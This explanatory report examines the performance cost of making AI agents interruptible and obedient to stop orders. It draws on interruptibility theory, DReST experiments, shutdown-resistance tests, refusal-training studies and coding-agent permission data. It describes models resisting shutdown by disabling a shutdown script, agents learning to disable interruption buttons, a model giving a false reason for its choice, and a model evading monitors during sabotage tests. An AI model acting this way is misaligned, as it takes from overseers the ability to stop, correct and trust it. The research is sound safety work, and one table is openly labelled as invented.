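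An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

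- Q-learning: **r + γ × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)**
- Sarsa: **r + γ × Q(s′, a<sub>next</sub>)**

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new situation, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, which may be one the operator imposed.

Suppose the robot steps into the yard, where its best next action is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. If γ is 0.9 and the step itself earns nothing, Q-learning's target is 9 whether or not the operator interrupts. Sarsa's target is 9 without an interruption and 0 with one. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate of the step's value will be about 4.5, and the robot may learn to avoid the yard.

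Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change, which is to update using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one imposed when the operator interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a similar fix exists for all methods that adjust the policy directly. Developers often train language models with such methods, so the result for Q-learning may not help those developers.

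### What "optimal in the limit" leaves out

These theorems describe what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, so an agent could perform badly for its first billion steps and still satisfy them. Orseau and Armstrong ran no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much performance an interruptible agent loses while it learns.

The conditions on exploration give a rough idea of the performance cost. One schedule that meets them has the agent act at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, and ignore calls for interruption with the same probability. An agent that nobody interrupts could explore with probability 1/n. Over 10,000 visits, the first agent would make about 200 random moves and the second about 10, a difference of about 2% of all moves, though one random move can waste many steps.

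On another schedule, both probabilities fall as 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of orders. Developers can scale these probabilities down, but the agent then explores more slowly. Both schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so less exploration might be enough in practice.

The definition of safe interruptibility causes a further loss, because a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, even when somebody will. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step without risk, or try to earn 1 per step by entering a state where the operator may interrupt it. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. The safe plan is always worth 1.8, while the riskier plan is worth 2 if nobody interrupts but less than 1.75 if the operator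 interrupts at least half the time. A safely interruptible agent chooses the riskier plan even when interruptions make it worth less than the safe one.

A safely interruptible agent chooses the riskier plan, so it gets at least 3% less than it could while the interruptions continue. An agent that had learned to avoid interruptions would choose the safe plan and, if the interruptions ended, would get 10% less than it could. Which agent is more useful therefore depends on whether the interruptions continue.

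An agent that doesn't plan for interruptions also has no reason to save its work before one. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent whose operators interrupt it for an hour every night at 2 a.m. People would want this agent to get its tasks in order beforehand, which Orseau and Armstrong think may need a completely different solution.

### Experiments and proposals from 2017

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the prediction about Q-learning in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. The route passes through a narrow corridor, where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted to prevent a collision with other workers. An interrupted agent stays where it is and keeps losing points until the run ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions.

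The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run, and removed the worst quarter of the results. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the code, which made it learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. A developer could therefore choose a suitable algorithm and still lose the benefit through an ordinary programming decision.

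The detour to the button lowered the score by only 4 points, but not pressing the button can reduce the average score by far more. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4. An agent that presses the button earns 36 points. An agent that doesn't press it earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30.

Leike and colleagues measured safe performance only on runs without an interruption, where 40 points is better than 36. Like conditional usefulness, this score excludes the work that an obedient agent doesn't finish, so it understates the cost of obedience. The average of −30 overstates that cost, because the points don't include any benefit to the workers whom the interruptions protect.

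When several agents learn together, interrupting one can distort what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. Although he still has full control of his car, he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Making each car safely interruptible by itself would not prevent this.

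El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem can be avoided if every agent observes what the others do and learns the value of each combination of actions. This takes a lot of computation, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million combinations in every situation. Agents that learn only about their own actions need less, but interruptions can mislead them even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. If an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point.

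The remedy is to tell every agent when the operator has interrupted any of them, and to exclude those steps from their training data, which wastes data. If an operator interrupts each of ten agents independently on 5% of steps, at least one agent will be interrupted on about 40% of steps. The agents would then need about 67% more steps to collect the same amount of usable data. This figure is only an illustration of how the remedy could lengthen training, because El Mhamdi and colleagues prove theorems and don't measure performance.

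In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When the operator presses the button, the robot halts and the operator can steer it to safety. Meanwhile, software connects the agent to a simulation of its workplace, where it keeps working and earning reward, so it has no loss of reward to learn from. When the interruption ends, a copy of the agent that has stopped learning drives the real robot back to work. The original stays in the simulation until the copy reaches a place with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

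In Riedl and Harrison's gridworld experiment, an agent earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, over 1,000 steps. If nobody uses the button to interrupt it, the agent spends 997 steps at work and earns 9,967 points. If a simulated person starts pressing the button after training, it spends 605 steps at work and earns 5,655. It doesn't disable the button, because it learned its behaviour before the interruptions began.

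The agent loses 43% of its reward in this case, and a simulation couldn't recover the lost work. A robot stacking simulated boxes would still earn reward, but its owner's real boxes would remain unstacked. The simulation must also be accurate, because the agent may learn to avoid interruptions if the simulated task is harder than the real one, or to seek them if it is easier. An accurate simulation might be practical to build for a warehouse robot, but it would be much harder to build for an agent that exchanges emails with real people.

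### The first DReST agents

The DReST reward, which pays an agent less for repeating the same trajectory-length, is compatible with algorithms like A2C that adjust the policy directly. Thornley and colleagues first tested it with a simpler algorithm of this kind, which stores its policy in a table. In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents for 131,072 rounds each, with these average results:

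| Reward | Conditional usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.936 | 0.20 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.99 |

The DReST agents scored 4% lower on conditional usefulness. Their loss of total return was probably larger. A neutrality score of 0.20 corresponds to choosing the long run about 97% of the time. An agent that always collected the best available coin would average 3 if it always chose the long run and 2.5 if it chose each length half the time, a loss of 17%.

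Thornley and colleagues call the training tax small, but it doesn't include either loss. They report that both kinds of agent became useful about equally quickly, without giving a figure for the difference.

Another experiment tested what happens when the developer can't estimate how much an agent could achieve in a run of each length, by removing that estimate from the reward. One coin was always worth 1, and the other's value varied from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a developer's estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten without making the agent choose almost the same length every time.

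An agent with a neutrality score of 0.5 chooses one run length 89% of the time. If the two runs are worth 10 and 1 and the agent favors the better one, it loses 10% of its total return, compared with 45% for an agent that chooses evenly. Developers could accept the lower score if moderately random agents would still refuse to give anything up to change their running time once deployed. Thornley and colleagues think this is plausible, but these experiments don't test it, because the agents always know how long a run will be if they press the button.

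### Performance in unfamiliar gridworlds

The first agents learned each gridworld separately. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported what happens when DReST agents face gridworlds they have never seen. They trained neural networks with A2C and with PPO, another widely used algorithm. They used 976 gridworlds for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. Many of these were rotated, reflected or shifted copies. The training set contained 34 distinct layouts, and the test set works out at 25 others in eight versions each. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and the scores are averages over five seeds:

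| Algorithm and reward | Conditional usefulness, training set | Conditional usefulness, test set | Neutrality, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On the test set, DReST agents scored 11% higher than default agents with PPO and 17% higher with A2C. Cullen and colleagues report the A2C gain as 18%, which fits the rounded score of 0.75 in their introduction but not the 0.742 in their table. On the training set, DReST agents scored 6% lower than default agents with PPO but slightly higher with A2C, so the paper's description of default agents as more useful on that set is correct only for PPO.

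With PPO, DReST slightly lowers performance in familiar gridworlds and raises it in unfamiliar ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random prevents *overfitting*, which means learning the details of the training examples instead of skills that work elsewhere. The fall in score from training to test was 49% smaller for DReST agents with PPO and 35% smaller with A2C. Scores varied little between seeds, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the result.

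Commercial agents may not show the same advantage. An agent trained on only 34 layouts can easily overfit, and more varied training helps a great deal. In a separate test after 20 million steps, PPO agents with DReST scored 0.510 when trained on the 34 layouts alone and 0.739 when trained on all 976 versions. Developers can also stop training before an agent overfits, which Cullen and colleagues didn't do.

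The comparison may also have favoured DReST because, for PPO, the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings with DReST but only 18 with the default reward. They used the same network design for both, and a wider search might have improved the default agents. A default agent with another source of randomness in its training would be a better comparison, because it would show whether the benefit comes from DReST or from randomness in general.

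The test scores also don't include the value of running longer. For example, the best possible result in a gridworld might be 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. If the PPO scores apply equally to both lengths, a default agent that always chooses the long run would collect about 2.67 on average. A DReST agent that chooses each length half the time would collect about 2.23, or 17% less, despite its higher score.

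### A language model with a delay button

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They described a gridworld in words and gave the model five options, such as pressing the delay button and collecting the more valuable coin. They trained it on 400 prompts and then tested it on 1,000 new ones with higher coin values.

With the default reward, the model pressed the button and took the more valuable coin every time. With DReST, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose any of the three inferior options. Both versions scored 1.000 for conditional usefulness, but the DReST version scored 0.966 for neutrality, while the default version scored 0.

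The coin values allow an estimate of the loss of total return. In the test prompts, the less valuable coin was worth between 30 and 50, and the other was worth more, up to 55. If every allowed value was equally likely, the two coins averaged 40 and 48. The default model therefore collected about 48 per prompt and the DReST model about 43.5, a loss of 9%. In the training prompts, the coins averaged about 10.5 and 18.3, so the same pattern of choices would lose 24%. The model is equally good at the task in both cases, but the extra time accounts for a larger share of the return in the training prompts.

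Both versions got a perfect score, so the task is too easy to show whether DReST makes a language model worse at difficult work. A minor concern is that, in one example, the DReST version justified a short run by claiming that pressing the button "will not provide any immediate advantage", although the button gave access to a coin worth twice as much. The training rewarded the choice, not the reason given for it. A larger agent that learned to invent reasons for random choices would be harder to supervise.

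A further test gave the model a chance to influence the person who decides when to shut it down. In the example that Cullen and colleagues provide, the choice is:

| Option | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 21 (90% likely) | 46 (10% likely) | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 8 (25% likely) | 30 (75% likely) | 24.5 |

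Over 100 prompts of this kind, the default version influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST version 47% of the time. Leaving the overseer alone means forgoing one coin out of 24.5 in this example, or about 4%, so the DReST version gave up little by interfering about half as often.

But a neutral agent would never influence the overseer here, because doing so would earn it fewer coins at either length. With only 100 prompts, 47% is also statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The model may have learned to choose at random whenever the options have different running times. The doubtful step in Thornley's argument is the inference that an agent trained to choose randomly will also refuse to give up reward for a longer run. The test shows less interference but not that refusal. A larger model might do better, since Thornley expects neutrality only from competent agents.

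### The measured training tax

In the gridworlds, Cullen and colleagues found no training tax. DReST agents overtook default agents on the test set within 10 million steps, a tenth of the full training run. With the language model, the DReST version became fairly useful almost as quickly as the default version but took much longer to reach a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues don't yet know why. One possible reason is that the default version has to learn only one answer to each prompt, whereas the DReST version has to keep two answers in balance while it eliminates the rest.

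The language-model result is probably the better guide to commercial agents, although both tasks are very simple. DReST also repeats each environment, for 32 rounds in these experiments, which could make the tax larger when tasks are long. If a developer can run 32,000 attempts at tasks that take an hour each, an ordinary agent could practise on 32,000 different tasks and a DReST agent on only 1,000. The disadvantage would be smaller in practice, because some common methods for training language models already repeat each task. The method used in the language-model experiment, for example, compares four answers to the same prompt.

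Counting training steps also leaves out the work of finding good settings. DReST adds two settings, the constant λ and the number of rounds in a series. With λ = 0.9 and 32 rounds, the factor that rewards variety stays between about 0.2 and 5. With λ = 0.5 and 64 rounds, it could fall below a billionth or rise to about 3 billion. Cullen and colleagues found that a low λ with a long series can make training unstable and the agent less useful. If λ is too close to 1 or the series is too short, the agent has little incentive to vary its running time. Finding a balance would add to what Leike calls the development tax, and a search that takes hours on a laptop could be very expensive with a large model.

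### An experiment that would settle the size of the tax

Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST in larger environments, including computer-generated video games and the benchmarks OSWorld, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, where agents operate desktop computers, websites and command lines. They also plan to train agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and measure how well they pursue goals overall. To estimate how much performance a commercial agent would lose by being made shutdownable, these experiments would need to compare agents under conditions similar to customer use.

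A suitable experiment would train three identical copies of a capable language model. The first would get an ordinary reward for completing long tasks, and the second would be trained with DReST. The third would get the ordinary reward plus a reward for obeying stop orders, to show whether DReST reduces performance more than a simpler method does. All three would have the same total compute, including compute used to search for good settings, and the same protection against overfitting.

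The agents would then work on unfamiliar tasks where shutdown could come at any time. In some tasks, an agent could give up part of its work to make a longer run more likely. In others, behaving badly would bring a small gain but probably lead the operator to end the run. The score would be the value of what the agent achieved, minus computing costs and any harm it did. Researchers would repeat the test with stop orders at different frequencies, and every agent would be subject to the same external stop.

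The tax at a fixed training budget would be the difference in average score between the default copy and each of the others. Researchers could keep training the weaker copy until it matched the default copy, and the extra computing would be its training tax. If it never caught up, the remaining gap would be a lasting loss of performance. If Thorstad's argument is right, the gap will widen as longer runs become more valuable. Thornley's argument implies that a neutral agent will do nearly as well as the default one in most tasks. The exceptions would mainly be tasks where it must give something up to keep running or where bad behaviour leads to shutdown.

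The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the default copy completes half its tasks and the true tax is 5%, so the DReST copy completes 47.5%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 6,300 independent runs of each agent, though fewer might be enough if both attempted the same tasks. Researchers would also need to record how often each copy tried to prevent or delay its shutdown. If the DReST copy did so as often as the default copy, even a small tax would not be justified.

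## Whether stopping on request costs language-model agents task performance

Training a language model to stop on request could reduce how much work it finishes if the same habit makes it both push past obstacles and ignore stop orders. The Llama model trained with DReST was too small, and its task too easy, to settle this. The evidence on larger models is indirect, since some researchers have tested whether models stop and others have measured what raises or lowers their scores.

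### A shutdown warning during a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the maths test in which xAI's Grok 4 and two other models avoided shutdown about nine times out of ten. The models ran a command to fetch each problem, and partway through they received a warning that running it again would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script first.

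The other two models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. According to Thorstad, asking them in the user's message to allow shutdown was enough to reduce their rates of resistance to 2% and 0%. Grok 4's rate fell only from 72% to 67% when the researchers added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance nearly disappeared only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

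The high initial rates are weak evidence of disobedience. Thorstad points out that the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. But the test is still useful for thinking about the shutdownability tax, because a model could solve the remaining problems only by disabling the shutdown script.

### What clearer instructions changed

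Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar test and used a stricter measure, which counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
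| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of the work with Palisade's code. In 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time, compared with 23% in Palisade's own tests. It never resisted with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

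Gemini's reasoning helps explain the change. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it typically wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Some of the actions counted as failures were ones a user might want, such as submitting the answers early.

If a sentence in the prompt is enough to make a model stop on request, it has almost no effect on performance when no stop order arrives, since it requires no training and adds only a few words to process. That is an inference, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't measure whether the sentence affected the model's success at maths. When a stop order arrives, obeying it can still greatly reduce performance. Their models had to submit all their answers at the end, so a model that complied at once lost everything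 it had solved.

A perfect record also doesn't rule out rare failures. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit rises to 0.6% for 500 runs and 3% for 100. These limits apply only to the test and wording used.

### How far a sentence in the prompt can reach

Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test. They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified version of the test. They conclude that models are so sensitive to wording that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They see it as better evidence of accident risk, where an agent does harm because nobody told it clearly what mattered most.

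A commenter on their post objects that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. The commenter thinks the models recognise that staying on helps them finish, but that current models give more weight to explicit instructions. A developer can write an instruction about shutdown, but not about every unwanted action that would help an agent reach its goal. The commenter also expects this kind of reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

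In the discussion that followed, a defender of the post replied that developers can prevent unwanted behaviour much more easily if they can state a constraint in plain language and have the model prioritise it. That is a reasonable answer for an agent whose developers know which orders it may receive. But the defender also said that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have removed the resistance, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Developers would have to anticipate the situations, write instructions for them and test the wording, which adds to the development tax even if the agent's performance doesn't suffer.

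The test also gave the models unusual freedom to interfere with their own shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interruptible AI, points out that a model's output has no effect until the surrounding program executes it. Whether people can halt a system therefore also depends on what that program permits. The paper adds that the experiments show shutdown resistance is possible, not that it is common.

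### Unfinished work in newer models

The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues, published in October 2026, used newer models and more realistic work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, two of the most capable models they tested, failed to comply with at most 0.3% of requests in any of the three settings when they could check a signature. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with up to 11.7%. A capable model can therefore also be obedient, but the tests didn't measure how much work each model could finish, so they don't show whether obedience lowered task performance.

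Some of the failures do look like persistence. Biyani and colleagues sorted the failures by the reason the model gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| The request seems suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| None given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

One stop order cited the model's use of 95% of its token budget. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, when stopping would waste more work. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it showed no clear trend.

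In all three settings, models complied most readily when told in the order that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This fits the idea that models resist in order to finish the work, since finishing cancelled work achieves nothing. The models' stated reasons may not be the real causes, though, and over half the failures on SWE-bench had no stated reason.

As in the maths test, agents often complied more when they had clearer information. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests and Kimi K3 with 29% when they had neither a trusted operator nor a signature to check. With the signature check, the rates fell to 0% and 4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception, as its rate rose from 7% to 9% with the check, but a difference that small could be chance. Much of the non-compliance therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the order, which developers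 can reduce without making agents less determined to finish their work.

### Telling agents to keep going

Developers have good reason to encourage persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends three reminders for every agent. The first is to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before handing back control. The second is to look things up with tools instead of guessing, and the third, which is optional, is to plan before each action.

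Together, these reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The guide doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports for its best set-up, the model would have started at about 35% in the first case and 46% in the second.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from persistence. In a separate comparison, asking the model to plan raised the score by 4%, but OpenAI gives no figure for the reminder to keep going. That reminder addresses GPT-4.1's tendency to hand control back before it had solved the problem, even though nobody had told it to stop, which is different from resisting shutdown.

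The wording could still conflict with an order to stop. OpenAI's sample prompt for coding includes the line "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem", which makes no exception for such an order. According to the guide, GPT-4.1 tends to follow whichever conflicting instruction is nearer the end of the prompt, so a later stop order would probably win. That is a tendency of one model, and a developer could remove the doubt by adding an exception. The exception might work less well beside the reminders in the developer's message, where Palisade found that instructions to allow shutdown were less effective.

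OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers almost the same reminder for developers who want fewer clarifying questions. The current advice, in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, is for GPT-6 Astra, which is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and so may stop when the user expects it to carry on. OpenAI provides a prompt telling it to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", with an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions. Another prompt tells it to do all the authorised work before asking for approval, so that the user has something concrete to review.

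OpenAI doesn't state how much these prompts raise GPT-6 Astra's score. The prompts suggest that some customers find it a problem when the model pauses to ask a question, but that is different from stopping when told to. According to the same guidance, users can send corrections while Astra is working, and it changes course when asked. OpenAI is therefore trying to sell Astra as both persistent and responsive, which would make little sense if it thought customers had to choose between the two.

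### What refusal training does to reasoning

The closest measurements of lost performance come from a different kind of safety training. Developers often train large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, in two stages: first to reason, then to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the second stage can weaken the reasoning ability developed in the first.

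They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusals, going through the examples five times. One set of examples used the same short line of thought before every refusal, and the other used long, reasoned ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the short-refusal training on a smaller model. They then tried having that model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. The groups averaged accuracy over different sets of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within each model:

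| Model and training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% | 49% |
| s1.1-32B, long refusals | 63.4% | 56.3% | 11% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | 68% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals in its own words | 57.8% | 48.7% | 16% |

The long refusals did less damage to the larger model but also left it less safe. It gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful questions, compared with under 1% after training on short refusals and 60% before either kind of training. Rewriting the examples gave a much better tradeoff, since the smaller model kept most of its reasoning and had an average safety score of 96.3%, compared with 99.5% with the original examples. Most of the original loss therefore came from training the model on text it had not written rather than from teaching it to refuse.

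Other methods reportedly reduce the loss further. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that the model reasons nearly as well as the original when safety training changes only a small set of added weights. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples and reports a good balance between safety and reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the training step itself. They calculate one direction of change that would make the model safer and another that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety direction:

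**g̃<sub>s</sub> = g<sub>s</sub> − (min(0, g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub>) / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²) × g<sub>r</sub>**

Here g<sub>s</sub> is the safety direction and g<sub>r</sub> is the reasoning direction. For example, if g<sub>r</sub> is (1, 0) and g<sub>s</sub> is (−1, 2), the safety step would undo one unit of reasoning. The formula changes the step to (0, 2), which leaves reasoning unchanged and keeps the rest of the safety improvement. Reasoning is only approximately preserved, because the formula ignores effects that matter when steps are large. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

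These results are only indirect evidence about shutdown. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, whereas a stop order usually interrupts harmless work already under way. The benchmarks consist mainly of exam-style questions, so a model could keep its score and still become too quick to abandon a six-hour coding job. The source of the training examples probably matters for shutdown too. A developer who trained a model on another model's examples of stopping might see a large drop in performance and blame it on shutdownability, when examples in the model's own words would have avoided most of the drop.

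### Authorised scope and capability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model before release, calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed. It also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

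Capability and restraint improved together from one model to the next, which suggests that a gain in one doesn't always reduce the other. Restraint may still have lowered performance, though. OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, and Astra might have scored even higher without the alignment work. Staying within scope is also different from stopping on request. An agent could edit only the files it has permission to edit, but keep editing them after its operator tells it to stop.

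OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognise when someone is evaluating them. It also monitors Astra's use of tools, which it says takes significant compute. Inside the company, the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. This monitoring is part of what an external stop requires, in addition to whatever resources the training took. In some tests, Astra evaded the internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, so a company relying on an external stop can't assume it will always know when to stop the agent.

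### A test with random stop orders

The experiment proposed for measuring DReST's tax already includes the comparison needed here, between an ordinary copy of a model and a second copy, trained with equal compute, that also learns to obey stop orders. The second copy should learn from examples of stopping in its own words, and both should attempt their tasks with and without an instruction to keep going until they finish. The instruction matters because the tax might appear only when somebody asks the agent to persist. With invented results, the comparison could look like this:

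| Training | Prompt | Uninterrupted tasks finished | Stop orders ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain | 50% | 2% |
| Ordinary | Keep going | 58% | 6% |
| With stop orders | Plain | 50% | 0.5% |
| With stop orders | Keep going | 52% | 0.5% |

Stop training doesn't seem to lower task performance with a plain prompt. When the prompt also says to keep going, the stop-trained copy finishes 52% of tasks instead of 58%, a relative drop of about 10%, because it benefits much less from encouragement. If it also finished 58%, agents could be trained to stop on request without becoming less persistent, and there would be no loss on uninterrupted tasks.

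The researchers would do better to leave half the tasks of each length uninterrupted and place one stop order at a random point in each of the others. If every step instead had a 2% chance of an order, 64% of 50-step tasks would receive one but only 18% of 10-step tasks, so the uninterrupted tasks would mostly be short ones. The test should also include forged orders, so that a copy can't score well on obedience by stopping for anyone. Distinguishing a 1% rate of ignored orders from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 orders for each copy.

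The comparison should also include the ordinary copy with a one-sentence instruction like Google DeepMind's, which puts shutdown above everything else. If that copy became as obedient as the specially trained one and still finished as many tasks, developers could skip the training.

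## What developers and users chose when oversight slowed the work

An agent that asks for permission is easier to control but slower to use, so how people handle those requests shows how much delay they will accept. Most of the public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar choice between control and speed in their own work, after agents in training and testing did things that nobody had authorised.

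### The time spent waiting for a yes

Suppose an agent has an eight-hour task and asks for approval 20 times, and its user takes ten minutes on average to reply. The agent spends 200 minutes waiting, so the job takes 680 minutes instead of 480 and the agent does 29% less work per hour. If the user sits at the keyboard and replies within 15 seconds, the agent loses at most five minutes, but the user can't do much else.

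Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, 194 of the 200 minutes that the agent in the example spends waiting would be for approvals the user was going to give anyway.

Users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, and reject 39% of plans. A plan gives them more to think about than a single command, and waiting ten minutes for one review adds only 2% to an eight-hour task.

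By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Manual approval was still the default, so these users had chosen to avoid it.

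### How much control the requests gave

Users lose little control by turning off permission requests they weren't reading. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks an agent's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

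The value of a review depends heavily on these rates. In the earlier example, a job earns $10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $50. A deployer would give up as much as 56% of the good outcome for a reviewer who caught every failure. The limit is about 49% for a reviewer who catches 89% of failures, but only about 8% for one who catches 13.6%, so a long wait for a user who approves by reflex is not worthwhile.

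The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

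### Interruptions by experienced users

Fewer approvals could mean that people supervise less or that they supervise differently. Anthropic studied this in early 2026 using millions of interactions. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, Blockchain News reports, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's summary, describes experienced users as letting Claude run and intervening only when needed.

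This is good evidence against treating automatic approval as a loss of interest in control, but weaker evidence that experienced users have more control overall. New users can refuse a command they dislike when Claude asks, so they may not need to interrupt, and some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may replace those refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, or may bring Claude harder work. The averages also don't show that the users who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt.

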